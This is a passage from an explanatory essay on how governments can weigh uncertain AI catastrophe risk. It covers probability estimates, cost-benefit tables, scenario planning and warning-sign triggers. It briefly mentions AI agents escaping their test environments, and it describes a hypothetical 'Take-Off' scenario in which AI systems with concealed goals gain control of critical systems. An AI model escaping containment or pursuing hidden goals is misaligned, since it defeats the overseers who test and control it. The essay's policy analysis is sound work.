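A government that rejects a policy as too expensive is assuming that the left-hand side is small, even if it never gives a number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object when policymakers treat a guess as a finding. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. They fear that experts express vague worries as precise-looking numbers, and that officials then take only a vague worry from those numbers.

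Uncertain forecasts are less of a problem if people start with the decision they have to make. A doctoral researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular choice. If the threshold is 1%, people who put the risk at 5% and at 50% can support the same policy. If it is 20%, their disagreement matters, and more evidence would be valuable.

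### What precaution costs

The strongest reason to act on a small risk of extinction is that nobody could learn from the mistake. But if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero justifies any measure to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on defences against aliens. It also doesn't help choose between policies that carry opposite risks. A pause might lower the chance that one country builds a misaligned AI but raise the chance that a more reckless rival builds one first.

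Sarma and colleagues describe more ordinary harms from regulation. It can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly written rules can also block AI tools that defenders need. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

Calculations that treat the loss from a disaster as finite give more useful answers. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems. The table compares that budget with a broad restriction on AI that costs $500 billion a year in lost benefits, a figure invented for illustration. It shows how much each would have to lower the annual chance of a disaster to be worth its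 cost.

| | For a $1 trillion disaster | For a $100 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation centre, $84 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Broad restriction, $500 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |

People who think the risk is low could still support the evaluation centre. The restriction needs much better evidence, both that the danger is large and that the policy would reduce it.

Precaution against AI also has more evidence behind it than precaution against aliens. AI agents have already escaped their test environments, and AI does a growing share of AI research. This evidence is enough to reject the comparison with purely imaginary disasters, but not to justify every proposed precaution.

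### Likely, possible and worth preparing for

Arguments about AI risk often mix three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is likely | Good reasons to give every premise a high probability, or several routes whose risks add up |
| Catastrophe cannot be ruled out | A believable route to disaster that no known fact blocks |
| Preparation is worth its cost | Reasons to think a policy would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh its costs and side effects |

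A single probability can hide the difference between the first two claims. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, which Lohn calls a *Belief* of 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides.

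Lohn applies the same idea to a 25% estimate of the risk from AI. One expert might give a weight of 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against it. Another might give them weights of only 0.001 and 0.003, leaving 0.996 for ignorance. Both experts might say 25%, because the evidence is three to one against catastrophe in each case. But the first has strong evidence that catastrophe probably won't happen, whereas the second knows almost nothing. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe separately. The weights are still judgements, but an official could use them to tell whether an expert's estimate comes mainly from evidence or from ignorance.

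IFP accepts the third claim but doubts how much AI progress will accelerate. It examined the letter in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI research. It found good evidence that automated research is advancing quickly, and weaker evidence that it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend, but as of August Epoch AI's independent tests did not. IFP also thought that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

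IFP still recommends 23 preparatory measures. It chose measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, let people keep adopting existing AI, and would be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The measures should also avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Better information about what happens inside AI companies fits these conditions well. Stricter chip export controls are harder to judge, because they might give the United States more time but could also make China less willing to cooperate on the checks that an agreement would need.

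### Planning with scenarios

Governments can also plan without choosing a probability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. For an earlier version, more than 70 experts helped officials identify five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the ones that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

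The 2026 version covers six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, its effect on jobs, and international cooperation. Progress slows in two of its scenarios and continues in two others. In the fifth, "Take-Off", leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A race between the United States and China pushes safety aside, and AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems.

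Officials can test a policy by asking how it would work in each scenario. Suppose Britain planned to inspect the three largest AI companies. In "Open Frontier", where many developers release powerful models that anyone can modify, the inspectors would miss much of the danger. In "Take-Off", they would be inspecting the right companies, but those companies would be American and might not let them in. Better protection for the computers that run hospitals and power stations would help in both scenarios.

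Scenarios don't show how much to spend on each possibility, and readers may assume that five scenarios presented side by side are equally likely. These five also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can use them to compare policies. "Take-Off" is therefore not a prediction of what will happen if Britain responds.

### Rules triggered by warning signs

Another approach is to agree in advance what to do if a measurable warning sign appears. Under IFP's version, AI companies would keep automating research until they crossed a danger threshold. Governments would then encourage them to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies that shift yet. Its example thresholds include an efficient method of breaking widely used encryption, a biological weapon that costs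 less than a set amount to make, and misaligned AI causing more than a set amount of harm.

The threshold has to leave time to respond. If a capability grows exponentially, then

*trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose a response takes six months and the danger depends on AI's time horizon. The response should then start when the horizon reaches about half the dangerous level if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or about a quarter if it doubles every 89 days. But nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous, and if progress sped up after the response started, even starting at a quarter could be too late.

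Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and got nearly full marks on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Experts may also disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold, and the right response may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would rather use warning signs to prompt a fresh assessment. This avoids a disruptive reaction to a misleading test score but lets officials explain away a real warning. Automatic triggers make most sense for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as an immediate inspection.

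### What forecasters still lack

Both methods would work better with better forecasts. Sarma and colleagues identify five gaps in current forecasting of artificial general intelligence.

| What is missing | Why it matters | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of forecasting models | Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce the results | Replications, rival models and deliberate attempts to find faults |
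| Forecasts that come due soon | Nobody has a track record on general AI | Tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away |
| Tests that stay informative | Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years | Independent groups that keep writing new tests |
| Models of how AI spreads through the economy | Nobody has a validated way to get from capability to economic effects | Better data on adoption, and more economists in the field |
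| Early warning of rapid progress | Companies hold the most useful data | Standard measures that companies can share securely |

Filling these gaps would help most in assessing the premises about speed, and much less in assessing whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if general AI arrives as soon as some company leaders expect, most of this work won't be ready in time. They recommend starting anyway, because preparing unnecessarily would be far less harmful than being caught unprepared.
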